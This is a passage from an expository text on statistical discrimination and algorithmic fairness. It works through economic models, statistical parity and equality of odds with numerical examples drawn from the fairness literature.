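So far, the gaps have come from differences in talent, in schooling or in who applied. Economists have shown that a gap can arise even when groups are equally skilled, everybody applies and the employer has no prejudice. This can happen through *statistical discrimination*, which means using a person's group as a clue to something the decision-maker can't observe.

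The economist Edmund Phelps proposed the standard model in 1972. An employer wants to know a worker's true skill, q, but sees only a test score, y = q + u, where u is random error. Phelps mostly assumed that black workers were less skilled on average and that the test was more reliable for them. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) kept the model but assumed that both groups had the same distribution of skill and that the test was less reliable for one of them. They thought it odd to begin a theory of discrimination with unequal ability, and pointed out that the SAT predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students.

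*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true skill. An employer who knows a group's reliability, γ, makes the best prediction by combining the group's average with the individual's score:

predicted skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × score.

The employer relies entirely on the score if γ is 1, and predicts the group's average for everyone if γ is 0, because the score then carries no information. The less reliable the test, the closer the predictions are to the group's average. The variance of predicted skill is γ times the variance of true skill.

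Suppose that true skill has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that the test's reliability is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. The standard deviation of predicted skill is then 0.89 in A and 0.71 in B. If the employer hires everyone whose predicted skill exceeds 1, it hires 13 per cent of A and 8 per cent of B. With a test that measured skill perfectly, it would have hired 16 per cent of each group.

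The employer has broken the condition that a person's chances depend only on their own qualities. An applicant from A needs a score of 1.25 to be hired, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, while an applicant from B needs a score of 2. If two applicants both have a true skill of 1.5, the one from A has a 69 per cent chance of being hired and the one from B has a 31 per cent chance. The employer hires about 64 per cent of the people in A whose true skill exceeds 1, but only 33 per cent of those in B. Equality of odds therefore fails along with statistical parity.

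The result reverses if the cut-off is low. An employer that needs many workers and rejects only those with a predicted skill below −1 would hire 87 per cent of A and 92 per cent of B, because an unreliable test also makes it hard to identify bad workers. B would also have the higher success rate if the employer ignored group membership and set a single pass mark of 1.5. About 14 per cent of B would pass and only 9 per cent of A, because random error gives more people in B very high scores that their skill doesn't justify.

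Aigner and Cain considered an extreme case where the test is perfect for white workers and useless for black workers, and a minimum wage makes it unprofitable to hire anyone not expected to be above average in skill. The employer would hire the better half of the white workers and none of the black workers, even though the two groups were equally skilled. Aigner and Cain thought this model fitted college admissions better than jobs, because in a labour market without the cut-off, workers with low predicted skill would still find work at lower wages. Both groups would then earn the same on average.

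To make the model produce unequal average pay without a cut-off, they supposed that employers dislike uncertainty and pay less to workers whose skill is harder to judge. They doubted that this could explain much of the real wage gap, because large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, the employers who care least about risk would bid up the underpaid group's wages, and a large pay penalty would make it profitable to devise a better test for that group.

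The effect is much stronger in a selective contest. In the example, A's success rate is about 1.7 times B's at a cut-off of 1, more than 5 times at a cut-off of 2 and about 36 times at a cut-off of 3. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a general result that Cornell and Welch proved in 1996. If employers can judge one group's candidates more precisely because those candidates can send more signals of their ability, the probability that this group takes all the places approaches one as the number of candidates per place grows.

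*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2023) examines how unequal precision affects the statistical criteria. In its model, the same share of men and women is qualified, and a test has three possible results. A top result proves that a person is qualified, a bottom result proves that they aren't, and a middle result gives the employer no information. The test gives a clear answer more often for one sex than for the other.

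Suppose that 40 per cent of each sex is qualified, and that the test gives a clear answer for 80 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, and a middle result for the rest. An employer that hires only people with the top result takes 32 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. If it also hires everyone with the middle result, it takes 52 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women. In both cases it treats men and women with the same result the same way.

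If the test gives clear answers about men more often than about women, the employer cannot satisfy equality of odds by hiring men and women with the middle result at different rates. If φ is the share of clear answers and d is the share of people with a middle result whom the employer hires, the true positive rate is φ + (1 − φ)d, and the share of unqualified people whom it correctly rejects is φ + (1 − φ)(1 − d). These add up to 1 + φ, whatever d is. Equality of odds would make the sum the same for both sexes, which is impossible if φ differs. Patty and Penn restricted the employer to rules that always hire people with the top result and always reject those with the bottom one. Without this restriction, it could satisfy equality of odds by discarding some of its clear answers about men, in effect making the test as bad for them as it is for women.

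Patty and Penn also thought that the argument for ignoring group membership may be misguided if the data are systematically noisier for one group. They cited Chouldechova and Roth's example, which again concerns unequal preparation for the SAT. A single prediction rule can't fit both groups, and the rule that makes the fewest mistakes overall will fit the majority because it has more members.

### Expectations that confirm themselves

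In the models above, people's skills don't depend on how employers treat them. That is unrealistic, because people train for jobs they expect to get. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers choose how much to train, and equally able groups face tests of different reliability. Employers give less weight to scores from the less reliable test, so the group that takes it gains less from training, and each group trains in proportion to the reliability of its test. If the reliability is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B, group B trains only five eighths as much as group A.

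Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, went further and made the groups identical in every respect except what employers expect of them. Even the test is equally reliable for both. In their model a worker can become qualified for a better job by, for example, working hard at school. The difficulty of becoming qualified varies from person to person, but its distribution is the same in both groups. Employers see a worker's group and test result, but not whether she is qualified.

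The following numbers fit their model. The better job is worth 0.7 to anyone who gets it, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A qualified worker passes 70 per cent of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. An unqualified worker gets an unclear result 20 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. An employer gains 2 by promoting a qualified worker and loses 3 by promoting an unqualified one, so it promotes everyone who passes and nobody who fails. Whether it promotes workers with unclear results depends on the share of workers it expects to be qualified.

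Suppose employers expect 56 per cent of group A to be qualified. Among 100 workers from A, they would then expect about 17 qualified and 9 unqualified people to have unclear results. Promoting everyone with unclear results brings a gain of 34 and a loss of 26, so the employers promote them. A worker in A knows that she is certain of promotion if she trains and has a 20 per cent chance if she doesn't. Training raises her chance by 80 points, which is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to her, so she trains if her cost is below that. As a result, 56 per cent of A become qualified, as the employers expected.

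Now suppose they expect 49 per cent of group B to be qualified. Among 100 workers from B, they expect unclear results from 14.7 qualified and 10.2 unqualified workers. Promoting them all would gain 29.4 from the qualified and lose 30.6 from the unqualified, so the employers turn them down. Workers in B who train get promoted 70 per cent of the time, and those who don't train never do. Training is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49 per cent of B train, and the employers' expectation is again correct.

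Qualification rates differ by only 7 percentage points, but employers promote 65 per cent of A and 34 per cent of B. No employer or worker has made a mistake. The gap does not reflect an inborn limitation of group B, because if employers had expected 56 per cent of B to be qualified, they would have been right about that too. No single employer can close the gap, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. The model doesn't explain why employers came to expect less of B than of A. Fang and Moro note that theories of this kind are better at explaining why inequality persists than how it began.

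Whether this case violates the assumption that motivation is equally distributed depends on what motivation means. If we measure it by who trains, the case violates the assumption, because fewer people in B train. But workers in B would train as much as workers in A if training paid them as well, so the assumption holds if motivation means how a person would respond to the same prospects. Rawls's principle seems to need the second meaning. Otherwise, employers could justify unequal prospects by pointing to the discouragement that those prospects caused.

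### Requiring equal rates

Coate and Loury then asked what would happen if the government required employers to promote the same share of both groups, which is statistical parity. The requirement works if raising the promotion standard always reduces promotions, even after workers have adjusted their training to it. Equal promotion rates are then possible only with equal standards, under which equally able groups train equally and employers' low expectations of B disappear. After that, the government could abolish the requirement without changing the outcome. As a rough rule, Coate and Loury expected the requirement to work if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best conditions.

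In the example, neither condition holds. Suppose group B makes up 5 per cent of all workers. Employers could equalise the rates by promoting fewer people from A, but they would lose many good workers, so they promote more people from B. They believe that 49 per cent of B are qualified, so they promote everyone with a pass or an unclear result. That brings B's rate to 59 per cent, and to reach 65 per cent they also have to promote about 14 per cent of those who failed. Workers in B now have less reason to train, because some who fail are promoted anyway. Training falls to 48 per cent, employers have to promote more of those who fail, and this continues until training settles at 44 per cent. Coate and Loury called this outcome a *patronizing equilibrium*.

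| | A, before and after | B, before | B, under the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Promotion rate | 65% | 34% | 65% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% | 37% |

The requirement achieves statistical parity, but fewer people in B are qualified than before, which gives employers better evidence for their low opinion of the group. If the government withdrew the requirement, employers would go back to rejecting people in B with unclear results. An equilibrium in which 56 per cent of each group trains also satisfies the requirement, but it is unstable. If employers expected even slightly less of B, the share of B that trains would gradually fall to 44 per cent.

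This outcome doesn't depend on the simple test in the example. Coate and Loury proved that it can also occur with smooth distributions of scores and costs, over a range of values, when the disadvantaged group is a small enough minority. They also considered forcing employers to apply the same standard to both groups, which would work at once but would require the government to see everything an employer knows about each worker. They thought it more reliable to reward workers directly for advancing, which strengthens the incentive to train.

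Coate and Loury's result shows that equal rates can do harm, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. Their model also fixes wages in advance, which Fang and Moro call a weakness because a hiring rule changes how profitable it is to employ people from each group. In a later model by Moro and Norman, firms set wages as they compete for workers. Training in one group reduces the incentive to train in the other, so group A can gain from group B's disadvantage, whereas in Coate and Loury's model the groups don't affect each other. Moro and Norman also found that requiring equal rates can lower the wages of the people the requirement is meant to help.

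Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, tested the prediction in a laboratory. They easily reproduced the good outcome, in which the stereotype disappears, but not the patronizing one, because their subjects trained more than the theory predicted. They attributed the extra training to the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to an outcome that is certain. A worker in B who trains is sure of promotion, which may be worth more to real people than the 0.7 in the calculation. One experiment doesn't settle how employers and school pupils behave over years, but it suggests that the patronizing outcome is less robust than the model implies.

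In *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Lang and Lehmann reviewed the theories and found that none yet explains the racial gaps in both wages and employment. Noisy tests and self-confirming expectations can lead equally talented groups to succeed at different rates, but how much of any actual gap they cause is an open question.

### Equal rates from an unequal contest

Even when talent and motivation are equally distributed across groups, equal success rates don't imply that equally talented and motivated people have equal chances, as the example from Lefranc and colleagues showed. The gap in success rates is then an average of the differences in chances between groups at each level of talent and motivation, and those differences can cancel out.

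If the employer with the noisy test sets the cut-off at a predicted skill of 0, the average of both groups, it hires exactly 50 per cent of each group and satisfies statistical parity. But an applicant from A with a true skill of 1 has a 98 per cent chance of getting the job, and an equally skilled applicant from B has an 84 per cent chance. For applicants with a true skill of −1, the chances are 2 per cent in A and 16 per cent in B. Compared with A, the better half of B loses as many jobs as the worse half gains. If we count everyone above average as qualified, the true positive rate is 85 per cent in A and 75 per cent in B, and the false positive rate is 15 per cent in A and 25 per cent in B.

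Success rates can also match because unequal chances offset unequal talent. Suppose that A's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher than B's, and that the judges add 0.2 standard deviations to the score of every contestant from B. The success rates will be equal at every cut-off, although two people with the same measured ability have different chances. Whether the contest is unfair depends on what the scores measure and why the averages differ, which can't be determined from the success rates. If the scores measure native talent, the bonus violates Rawls's principle, because it gives equally talented people unequal prospects. If they measure developed ability, and B's lower average comes entirely from worse schooling, the bonus gives equally talented people the same prospects.

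## Statistical parity and the claim that all groups are equal

An employer can't tell from success rates whether its contest is fair, so anyone who wants to enforce statistical parity needs another reason. The most common one is that the groups are equal and only their records differ. Friedler and colleagues worked out what this claim must mean for parity to follow from it, and Hertweck and colleagues later asked whether it morally justifies parity.

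### Two assumptions about the record

A college might want students with grit, which means perseverance towards a goal, but have only a questionnaire in which applicants rate their own grit. The college can't measure grit directly to check the answers, so it has to assume something about how well they reflect applicants' actual grit. Friedler and colleagues described two assumptions it could make.

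*What you see is what you get* is the assumption that records are accurate, so applicants with similar ability have similar records and applicants with very different ability have very different records. *We're all equal*, in its strict form, is the assumption that developed ability has almost the same distribution in every group. Both can be true, and then the groups' records will look alike and the college has nothing to correct. When the records differ a lot between groups, at least one of the assumptions must be false, so people treat them as rivals.

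Friedler and colleagues also defined two goals for a procedure. It is *fair* if people with similar ability get similar decisions, and *non-discriminatory* if the steps from ability to decision don't distort the distances between groups much more than the distances within each group. They proved that statistical parity is non-discriminatory if the groups are equal in developed ability, however badly the record distorts that ability.

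An invented example shows why the proof depends on the groups being equal. Selling ability averages 60 points in group A and has a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups. A's record is accurate, and the employer hires the best 30 per cent of A. B's record averages 45 points in every row of the table, but B's true average ability varies from row to row.

| B's true average | B's average on the record | B's success rate, one pass mark on the record | B's success rate, one pass mark on true ability | B's success rate under parity |
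|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| 55 | 45 | 2% | 15% | 30% |
| 45 | 45 | 2% | 2% | 30% |

The employer sees the same records in all three cases. If B's true average is 60, parity gives the result the employer would get if it could see ability directly, as long as the record ranks the members of B correctly among themselves. If the true average is 55, a single pass mark on the record admits 2 per cent of B when 15 per cent are good enough. Parity then overcorrects, because it admits people from B with an ability of 61 and rejects people from A with 65. Friedler and colleagues would call this discrimination against group A. If the true average is 45, the record is accurate, so there is no distortion for parity to correct.

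They concluded that the choice of procedure has to depend on which assumption one makes. The middle row fits neither assumption, and real cases may often look like it. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines a further worldview, which it presents as more realistic than the earlier ones, and a matching fairness criterion. The table also omits a possibility that Binns (2019) raised in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. Members of an under-represented group might prove more able than everyone else once the bias against them is accounted for, and equal success rates would then give them too little.

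Friedler and colleagues also allowed a looser reading of "we're all equal". Under this reading, the groups may differ in ability, but the college should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the local school. A college that sees admissions as a way to make society more equal could admit people from different social classes at about the same rate. Following the economist John Roemer, they suggested that people who disagree about this have different views on when in a person's life opportunities should be equal, and from what age her own effort should count.

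They noted that both readings lead to the same mathematics. But the strict reading is a claim about how able people are, so evidence could refute it. Evidence about present ability doesn't bear on the looser reading, which depends on whether the gap would vanish if the schools were equal and whether a college should act as if it had vanished.

### Measurement bias and life's bias

Hertweck and colleagues added potential as a separate stage because they objected to merging the two readings. "We're all equal" can then mean that groups are equal in potential or in developed ability, and a person can believe either claim without the other. They call a gap that opens between developed ability and the record *measurement bias*, and one that opens between potential and developed ability *life's bias*. Life's bias arises through schools, parents' money and connections, or stereotypes, and despite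 its name it need not be unjust.

A lending example from Binns illustrates both. A bank's records show that women have repaid their loans less often than men. Binns found a gap of 11 percentage points in a widely used German data set. Measurement bias could explain the gap if clerks let men pay late without marking it against them, making equally reliable women look worse. Life's bias could explain it if more women than men are single parents with unpredictable expenses, and women really do repay less often.

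Hertweck and colleagues took a rule from Friedler and colleagues and revised it step by step. Each version has the form "enforce statistical parity if, and only if, the following is true".

| Version | Groups are equal in | and there is |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | developed ability | measurement bias |
| Extended to upbringing | potential | measurement bias or life's bias |
| Limited to injustice | potential | measurement bias or unjust life's bias |
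| For accurate records | potential | unjust life's bias |

Under the original rule, the bank should enforce parity if lenient clerks explain the whole gap, but not if single parenthood explains it, because women's ability to repay is then actually lower. Hertweck and colleagues thought this would not satisfy anyone who cares about moral fairness, since injustice may have shaped that ability.

Their argument for extending the rule is about responsibility. A woman didn't choose the clerks' leniency towards men, so she shouldn't lose a loan over it. By the same reasoning, she shouldn't lose a loan over the circumstances in which she grew up, since she didn't choose those either. They acknowledged in a footnote that the two cases are not quite alike. Someone who does equally good work but has a worse record can also complain that she has earned as much as her rival, which someone whose talent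 never developed can't. A person who believes in reward for merit but not in the argument from responsibility can therefore accept the original rule and reject the extension.

The extended rule corrects too much, because some of life's bias does not seem unjust. Some philosophers hold that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if this raises the children's test scores. On this view, if the habit is more common in one culture than in another, the resulting gap does not have to be corrected. A luck egalitarian would disagree, since no child chooses her parents. Luck egalitarians do accept gaps that come from people's own choices, but Hertweck and colleagues found it hard to believe that whole groups with equal potential would choose differently without some cause that their members had not chosen. Whether a gap calls for parity therefore depends on one's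 theory of justice as well as on the facts.

The version limited to injustice still requires full parity whenever there is any measurement bias, even if that bias explains only a small part of the gap. If lenient clerks account for 2 of the 11 points and an innocent cause such as bedtime stories accounts for the other 9, the rule would require the bank to close all 11. Hertweck and colleagues did not run into this problem because they set measurement bias aside before testing the rule.

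That left them with the version for accurate records, which they called "We're All Equal But There Is Injustice". In their hiring example, every group has the same average potential for selling, but members of a poorer group have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. The company then sees CVs that accurately record unjust differences.

### A disorder and a flood

To refute the rule, Hertweck and colleagues imagined a case in which groups have equal potential and there is injustice, but parity would be wrong. A painful congenital disorder greatly shortens life. Every child has the same risk of it at conception, which is when they assess potential, because society already affects a child in the womb. The risk rises if the mother breathes certain pollutants during pregnancy. Discrimination keeps mothers in the "green" group poor, so more of them live beside chemical factories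 than mothers in the "orange" group. An expensive therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes a migraine about once a month. A harmless and perfectly accurate test identifies who will fall ill.

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 green children and 10 of every 1,000 orange children would develop the disorder. Doctors who follow the test treat 3 per cent of the green children and 1 per cent of the orange ones, which violates parity. To equalise the rates, they could leave 20 of the green children who need treatment untreated, treat 20 healthy orange children and give them migraines, or do some of each. Any of these changes would harm some children and help none. Hertweck and colleagues concluded that no individual has even a weak complaint against the accurate decision. This is a stronger claim than saying that the accurate decision does the most good overall, because here nobody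 loses for the sake of others.

They expected the objection that the therapy benefits only some of the people who could get it. They replied that this is common, since a student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a parolee may reoffend and end up with a worse record. The reply is fair, but jobs differ from the therapy in other ways. The doctors can treat everyone who needs the therapy, while an employer has fewer jobs than applicants. The applicant who did odd jobs instead of an internship wants the offer, and she can complain if she doesn't get it. The disadvantaged group also needs the therapy more often, so parity would work against the victims of the injustice. The example refutes the rule as a general statement, but a narrower rule about scarce goods that everyone wants could still hold.

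To refute the rule from the other side, Hertweck and colleagues describe a case in which parity seems right without equal potential or injustice. A flood has stranded people in a city and its suburbs, and an automated system decides where to send rescue drones. Most orange people live in the crowded city and most green people in the suburbs. Nobody forced them to live apart, but they have a slight, inborn preference for neighbours of their own group, and the economist Thomas Schelling showed that such mild preferences can segregate a population over time. Drones save more people in densely populated areas, so a system that maximises rescues sends most of them to the city, and an orange person is perhaps ten times as likely to survive. Hertweck and colleagues consider this unfair because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody should die for living in a suburb.

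Parity can greatly reduce the number of people rescued in such a case. Suppose 500 people from each group are waiting, the orange ones all in the city and the green ones all in the suburbs. The service has 100 flights, and each flight can rescue four people in the city or one in the suburbs.

| Flights to the city | Flights to the suburbs | Orange people rescued | Green people rescued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
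| 100 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Full parity saves 160 people instead of 400. Hertweck and colleagues wanted a compromise between the number of rescues and the balance between groups, and they admitted that this example is less robust than the one about the disorder. The example supports the view that equal rates can matter even where nobody has suffered an injustice, but not that the rescue service should fully equalise them.

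Comparing colours is also a proxy for comparing places. The people with a complaint are those in the suburbs, whatever their group. If 100 of the green people lived in the city, the service could satisfy parity by rescuing them and 100 orange people, without ever flying to a suburb. The idea that every stranded person equally deserves rescue makes equal chances attractive here, and Heidari and colleagues derived parity from the same premise.

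In both examples, the right decision depends on how it affects people, which the rule leaves out. Hertweck and colleagues suggested that anyone judging a statistical criterion should consider both the causes of the gap and how decisions distribute benefits and harms.

### Equal rates and unfair choices

An employer can satisfy parity and still treat individuals unfairly. Dwork and four co-authors gave three examples in *Fairness Through Awareness*. In one, *reduced utility*, an organisation that doesn't know two groups' customs recruits economists and gets the most talented people from only one group.

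In the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their failures will justify rejecting the group later. Dwork and colleagues mentioned a variant in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but make little effort to invite the best ones. Friedler and colleagues replied that the interview is not the real decision, and that an auditor who counts job offers will find the discrimination. Their reply answers the variant but not the original example, in which the unqualified people do get the jobs.

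*Subset targeting* exploits the fact that parity for a group doesn't guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser can show an advertisement to the same share of women as of men, but choose women who are likely to want the product and men who almost certainly don't. Nearly all the customers will then be women. An employer could do the same by showing a job advertisement to male engineers and retired women.

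All three examples involve choosing the wrong people from one group, so an obvious fix is to require selecting the best people within each group, as well as equal selection rates. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) combines parity with optimisation this way and presents the result as a form of proportional equality, an idea it traces to Plato and Aristotle. This fix works when an employer is careless, but it does less when the employer wants the group to fail or doesn't know which of its members are talented. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) observes that people can game several statistical criteria, but that parity is particularly easy to game.

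Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and of Hardt and colleagues, and found the case against parity "rather weak". One reason to agree is that Dwork's examples only show that parity is not enough for fairness. Equality of odds is not enough either, and an advertiser can target subsets under that criterion too. The objection that parity excludes even a perfect predictor goes further, because it suggests that fairness doesn't require parity at all. Moritz Hardt made this objection in a blog post, *approaching fairness* (2016), and called any paper that adopts parity as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed", though he allowed that parity is reasonable in some applications.

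Dwork and colleagues also described what can go wrong without parity. In their example, a lender has 100 potential customers from a minority and 900 from the majority, and 90 people in each group have low credit scores. The lender shows a good offer to people with high scores and a modest one to people with low scores, which seems fair. If the lender dislikes the minority, it can replace the modest offer with a hostile message that drives customers away. It then loses 90 per cent of the minority but only 10 per cent of the majority, even though it treats people with the same score alike.

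This gives anyone with some distrust of the lender a reason to watch success rates, without assuming anything about talent. But enforcing parity would be drastic. Nearly all of the minority have low scores, so the lender could give both groups the same chance of the good offer only by ignoring the scores almost completely. Dwork and colleagues considered that outcome fair but useless to the lender.

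### Doubt about the record

An employer can check parity without true labels. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes this as an advantage because objective labels are often scarce. It also shows that parity is equivalent to demographic population representativity, a measure that some legal frameworks recommend.

Even where labels exist, they may be unreliable. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, listed labels that depend on human judgement, such as whether a CV matches a job, whether a social media post is offensive, or whether a college should admit a student. If the judges are prejudiced, a model trained on their labels will reproduce the prejudice and look accurate. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, gave the example of police who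 distort reoffending figures by watching some populations more closely than others. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the label unreliable.

However, distrust of a label is a reason to ignore it, not to expect equal rates. The employer with the three-row table may be sure that B's record is unfair and still not know whether 3 per cent of B deserve a job, or 15, or 30. Parity is the right correction only if the groups are equal in developed ability, so this argument needs the same assumption as the one by Friedler and colleagues. It avoids a premise about potential but needs a stronger one, since groups with equal potential and unequal schools will differ in developed ability. Without labels, the employer also can't check whether the people selected from each group are any good.

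Some people may want to split the difference, and McNamara proved that equality of odds already does so. Under that criterion,

gap in success rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates.

The employer who selected 56 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B had a multiplier of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which turned a 30-point gap in base rates into an 18-point gap in selection rates. An employer who predicts perfectly has a multiplier of 1 and reproduces the whole gap, and one who selects at random has a multiplier of 0 and satisfies parity. So the size of the correction depends on how accurate the employer is and not on how biased the labels are, which is what a correction for bias should depend on.

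### Redress

Parity may also be a way to make up for injustice. Binns described a college whose applicants from one group have to overcome more adversity to reach the same SAT score, and face more obstacles once they arrive. Foulds and Pan noted that such adversity can include chronic stress, poor access to healthcare and bullying, which reduce students' "cognitive bandwidth". If the college bases its decisions on accurate predictions of grades, those decisions will then reflect past injustice.

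Binns argued that the college should first decide what caused the gap. If it blames unjust structures, it can enforce parity, or it can add points to the disadvantaged group's scores, say 100, and then treat applicants with equal adjusted scores alike. If it blames personal choices, it can leave the scores alone and use calibration, which allows unequal success rates. He wanted to show that the supposed conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals is really a disagreement about causes. In his view, a rejected applicant who scored higher than some successful ones can't claim unfair treatment without disputing the college's explanation of the gap.

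Parity and bonus points have the same effect only when adversity explains the whole gap. If the groups' averages differ by 150 points and adversity accounts for 100, the bonus leaves a gap of 50, while parity closes it. Binns made the same point when he suggested that the simplest workable assumption may sometimes be that disadvantage fully accounts for the gap.

Foulds and Pan illustrated the case for redress with President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 speech at Howard University. Two people run a hundred-yard race, one of them in shackles. When the judges stop the race, the shackled runner has covered ten yards and the other fifty. If the judges took off the shackles and let the race continue, he would still be forty yards behind. It would be more just to let him make up the forty yards or to start the race again.

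The two remedies differ in what they assume about the runners. Moving the shackled runner forward by forty yards gives him back what he lost only if, without shackles, he would have run as fast as the other man. Starting again requires no such assumption, because the new race will show how fast each can run. Statistical parity is like moving the runner forward. The injustice justifies some correction, but closing the whole gap is the right amount only if talent is equal or nearly equal. Restarting the race would mean reforming schools, which an employer can't do. Binns also thought that people who blame unjust structures should ask how to change them, instead of "papering over them" with adjustments to a model.

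The American legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that it is wrong to *compound* an earlier injustice by relying on evidence that reflects it, even for decision-makers who had no part in that injustice. Her argument doesn't require estimating what people have lost. According to *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), she took inspiration from medical scientists who refuse to reuse data from Nazi experiments that they had nothing to do with. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) applies her idea to predictive policing. On this view, housing policy and economic exclusion produced racially unequal crime figures, and a police force that sends its patrols where the figures are high compounds that injustice.

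Hellman's argument doesn't depend on any claim about talent, but it doesn't lead to parity either. It gives a bank a reason to set aside certain evidence, and the resulting success rates may still differ between groups. The argument is also hard to limit. If injustice has made some people less able to repay, even a perfectly accurate record of missed payments reflects that injustice, but a bank that ignored the record would lend to people who can't pay. *Evidence Without Injustice* rejects Hellman's account, among others, as inadequate and proposes a counterfactual test instead.

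Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, proposed a way to correct part of a gap and leave the rest. They separated the causal routes by which group membership affects a decision, then applied the legal idea of business necessity, which lets an employer or lender defend a practice with unequal effects because the business needs it. If business necessity excuses none of the routes, the decision must satisfy statistical parity. If it excuses all of them, the decision must satisfy *predictive parity*, under which the same prediction is equally reliable for every group. Most cases fall in between. The bank could, for example, count unpredictable expenses and disregard late payments that clerks recorded only for women. Someone must still decide which routes to excuse, and Binns doubted that decision-makers always have the legitimacy to settle such questions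 for the people they judge.

### Equality between groups as a goal

Some people want groups to do equally well, whatever causes the gaps between them. Foulds and Pan noted that few researchers defend this view explicitly, perhaps because those who hold it find it self-evident. They distinguished predicting who will repay a loan from deciding who should get one. A bank could predict repayment perfectly and still have reasons not to lend on those predictions alone, because loans and college places are resources and their distribution affects how equal a society is. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) connects parity with *collectivist egalitarianism*, a group-based theory of distributive justice, and gives two standard objections to parity, that it ignores merit and reduces efficiency.

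Foulds and Pan imagined a parent with one toy and two children, one of whom has behaved slightly better, and thought it fairer for the children to share the toy than for the better-behaved child to get it. This is convincing for toys, because children can take turns. But a job usually goes to one person, and statistical parity divides jobs among groups rather than individuals. If 10 per cent of the population holds the good jobs before employers adopt parity, 10 per cent may well hold them afterwards, and the gap between those people and everyone else will be the same. An egalitarian who cares about individuals would reduce inequality more through higher taxes or better pay at the bottom.

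An argument from integration avoids this objection, because its aim is for members of different groups to work and govern together. A city might want police officers from every neighbourhood so that residents trust the force, whether or not the neighbourhoods contain equally good candidates. But parity is a poor measure of integration, because applicants from every neighbourhood can succeed at the same rate even when few people from some neighbourhoods apply. The city would care how many officers came from each neighbourhood, and it might be content if a neighbourhood with a quarter of the population supplied a fifth of the force.

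## Equality of odds and what the true label stands for

Equality of odds allows one group to succeed far more often than another, so it doesn't assume that talent and motivation are equally distributed. Arif Khan and colleagues mistakenly thought that it does, like statistical parity. It instead assumes that the true label fairly measures something on which the employer may judge people.

### Base rates and success rates

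Let p be a group's base rate, T its true positive rate and F its false positive rate. The group's success rate, p × T + (1 − p) × F, can be written as

F + p × (T − F).

Under equality of odds, T and F are the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's success rate from the other's leaves

R(A) − R(B) = (p of A − p of B) × (T − F).

By McNamara's formula, the gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or T equals F. If T equals F, a qualified applicant has no better chance of being selected than an unqualified one.

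In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak prove this as a theorem and illustrate it with an invented bank. The bank has 8,000 mortgage applications, too many to investigate them all, so it investigates only the applicants it predicts will repay on time. Of the 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repay on time, a base rate of 33 per cent, compared with 200 of the 2,000 young workers, a base rate of 10 per cent. The table shows four ways the bank could select applicants, with the figure for experienced workers first in each cell.

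| Setting | True positive rate | False positive rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| B | 70% and 70% | 30% and 30% | 43% and 34% |
| C | 70% and 70% | 10% and 26% | 30% and 30% |
| D | 45% and 80% | 30% and 30% | 35% and 35% |

At B the bank selects 140 + 540 = 680 of the 2,000 young workers, or 34 per cent. One of the paper's tables mistakenly gives 0.33, while another gives 0.34. The 9.3-point gap in selection rates equals the 23.3-point gap in base rates times (0.7 − 0.3).

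Only A satisfies both criteria, but it is useless to the bank because the people it selects from each group repay exactly as often as that group's applicants, 33 per cent for experienced workers and 10 per cent for young ones. At C, the bank achieves parity by selecting 600 young workers, 460 of whom will not repay on time.

No other setting would help. If the bank fixes the success rate at q, each group's T and F must satisfy p × T + (1 − p) × F = q. On a graph with F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis, this is a line with a slope of −2 for the experienced workers and −9 for the young ones. Lines with different slopes cross only once, and these cross where T = F = q, which is a lottery. Bargh and colleagues point out that the conflict arises even if the model ignores age and works equally well for both groups, so they advise checking the base rates before drawing conclusions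 from success rates.

Equality of odds leads to equal success rates only if the groups have equal base rates. Base rates describe people at the time of selection, after upbringing and schooling have affected their talent, so this condition does not include talent itself.

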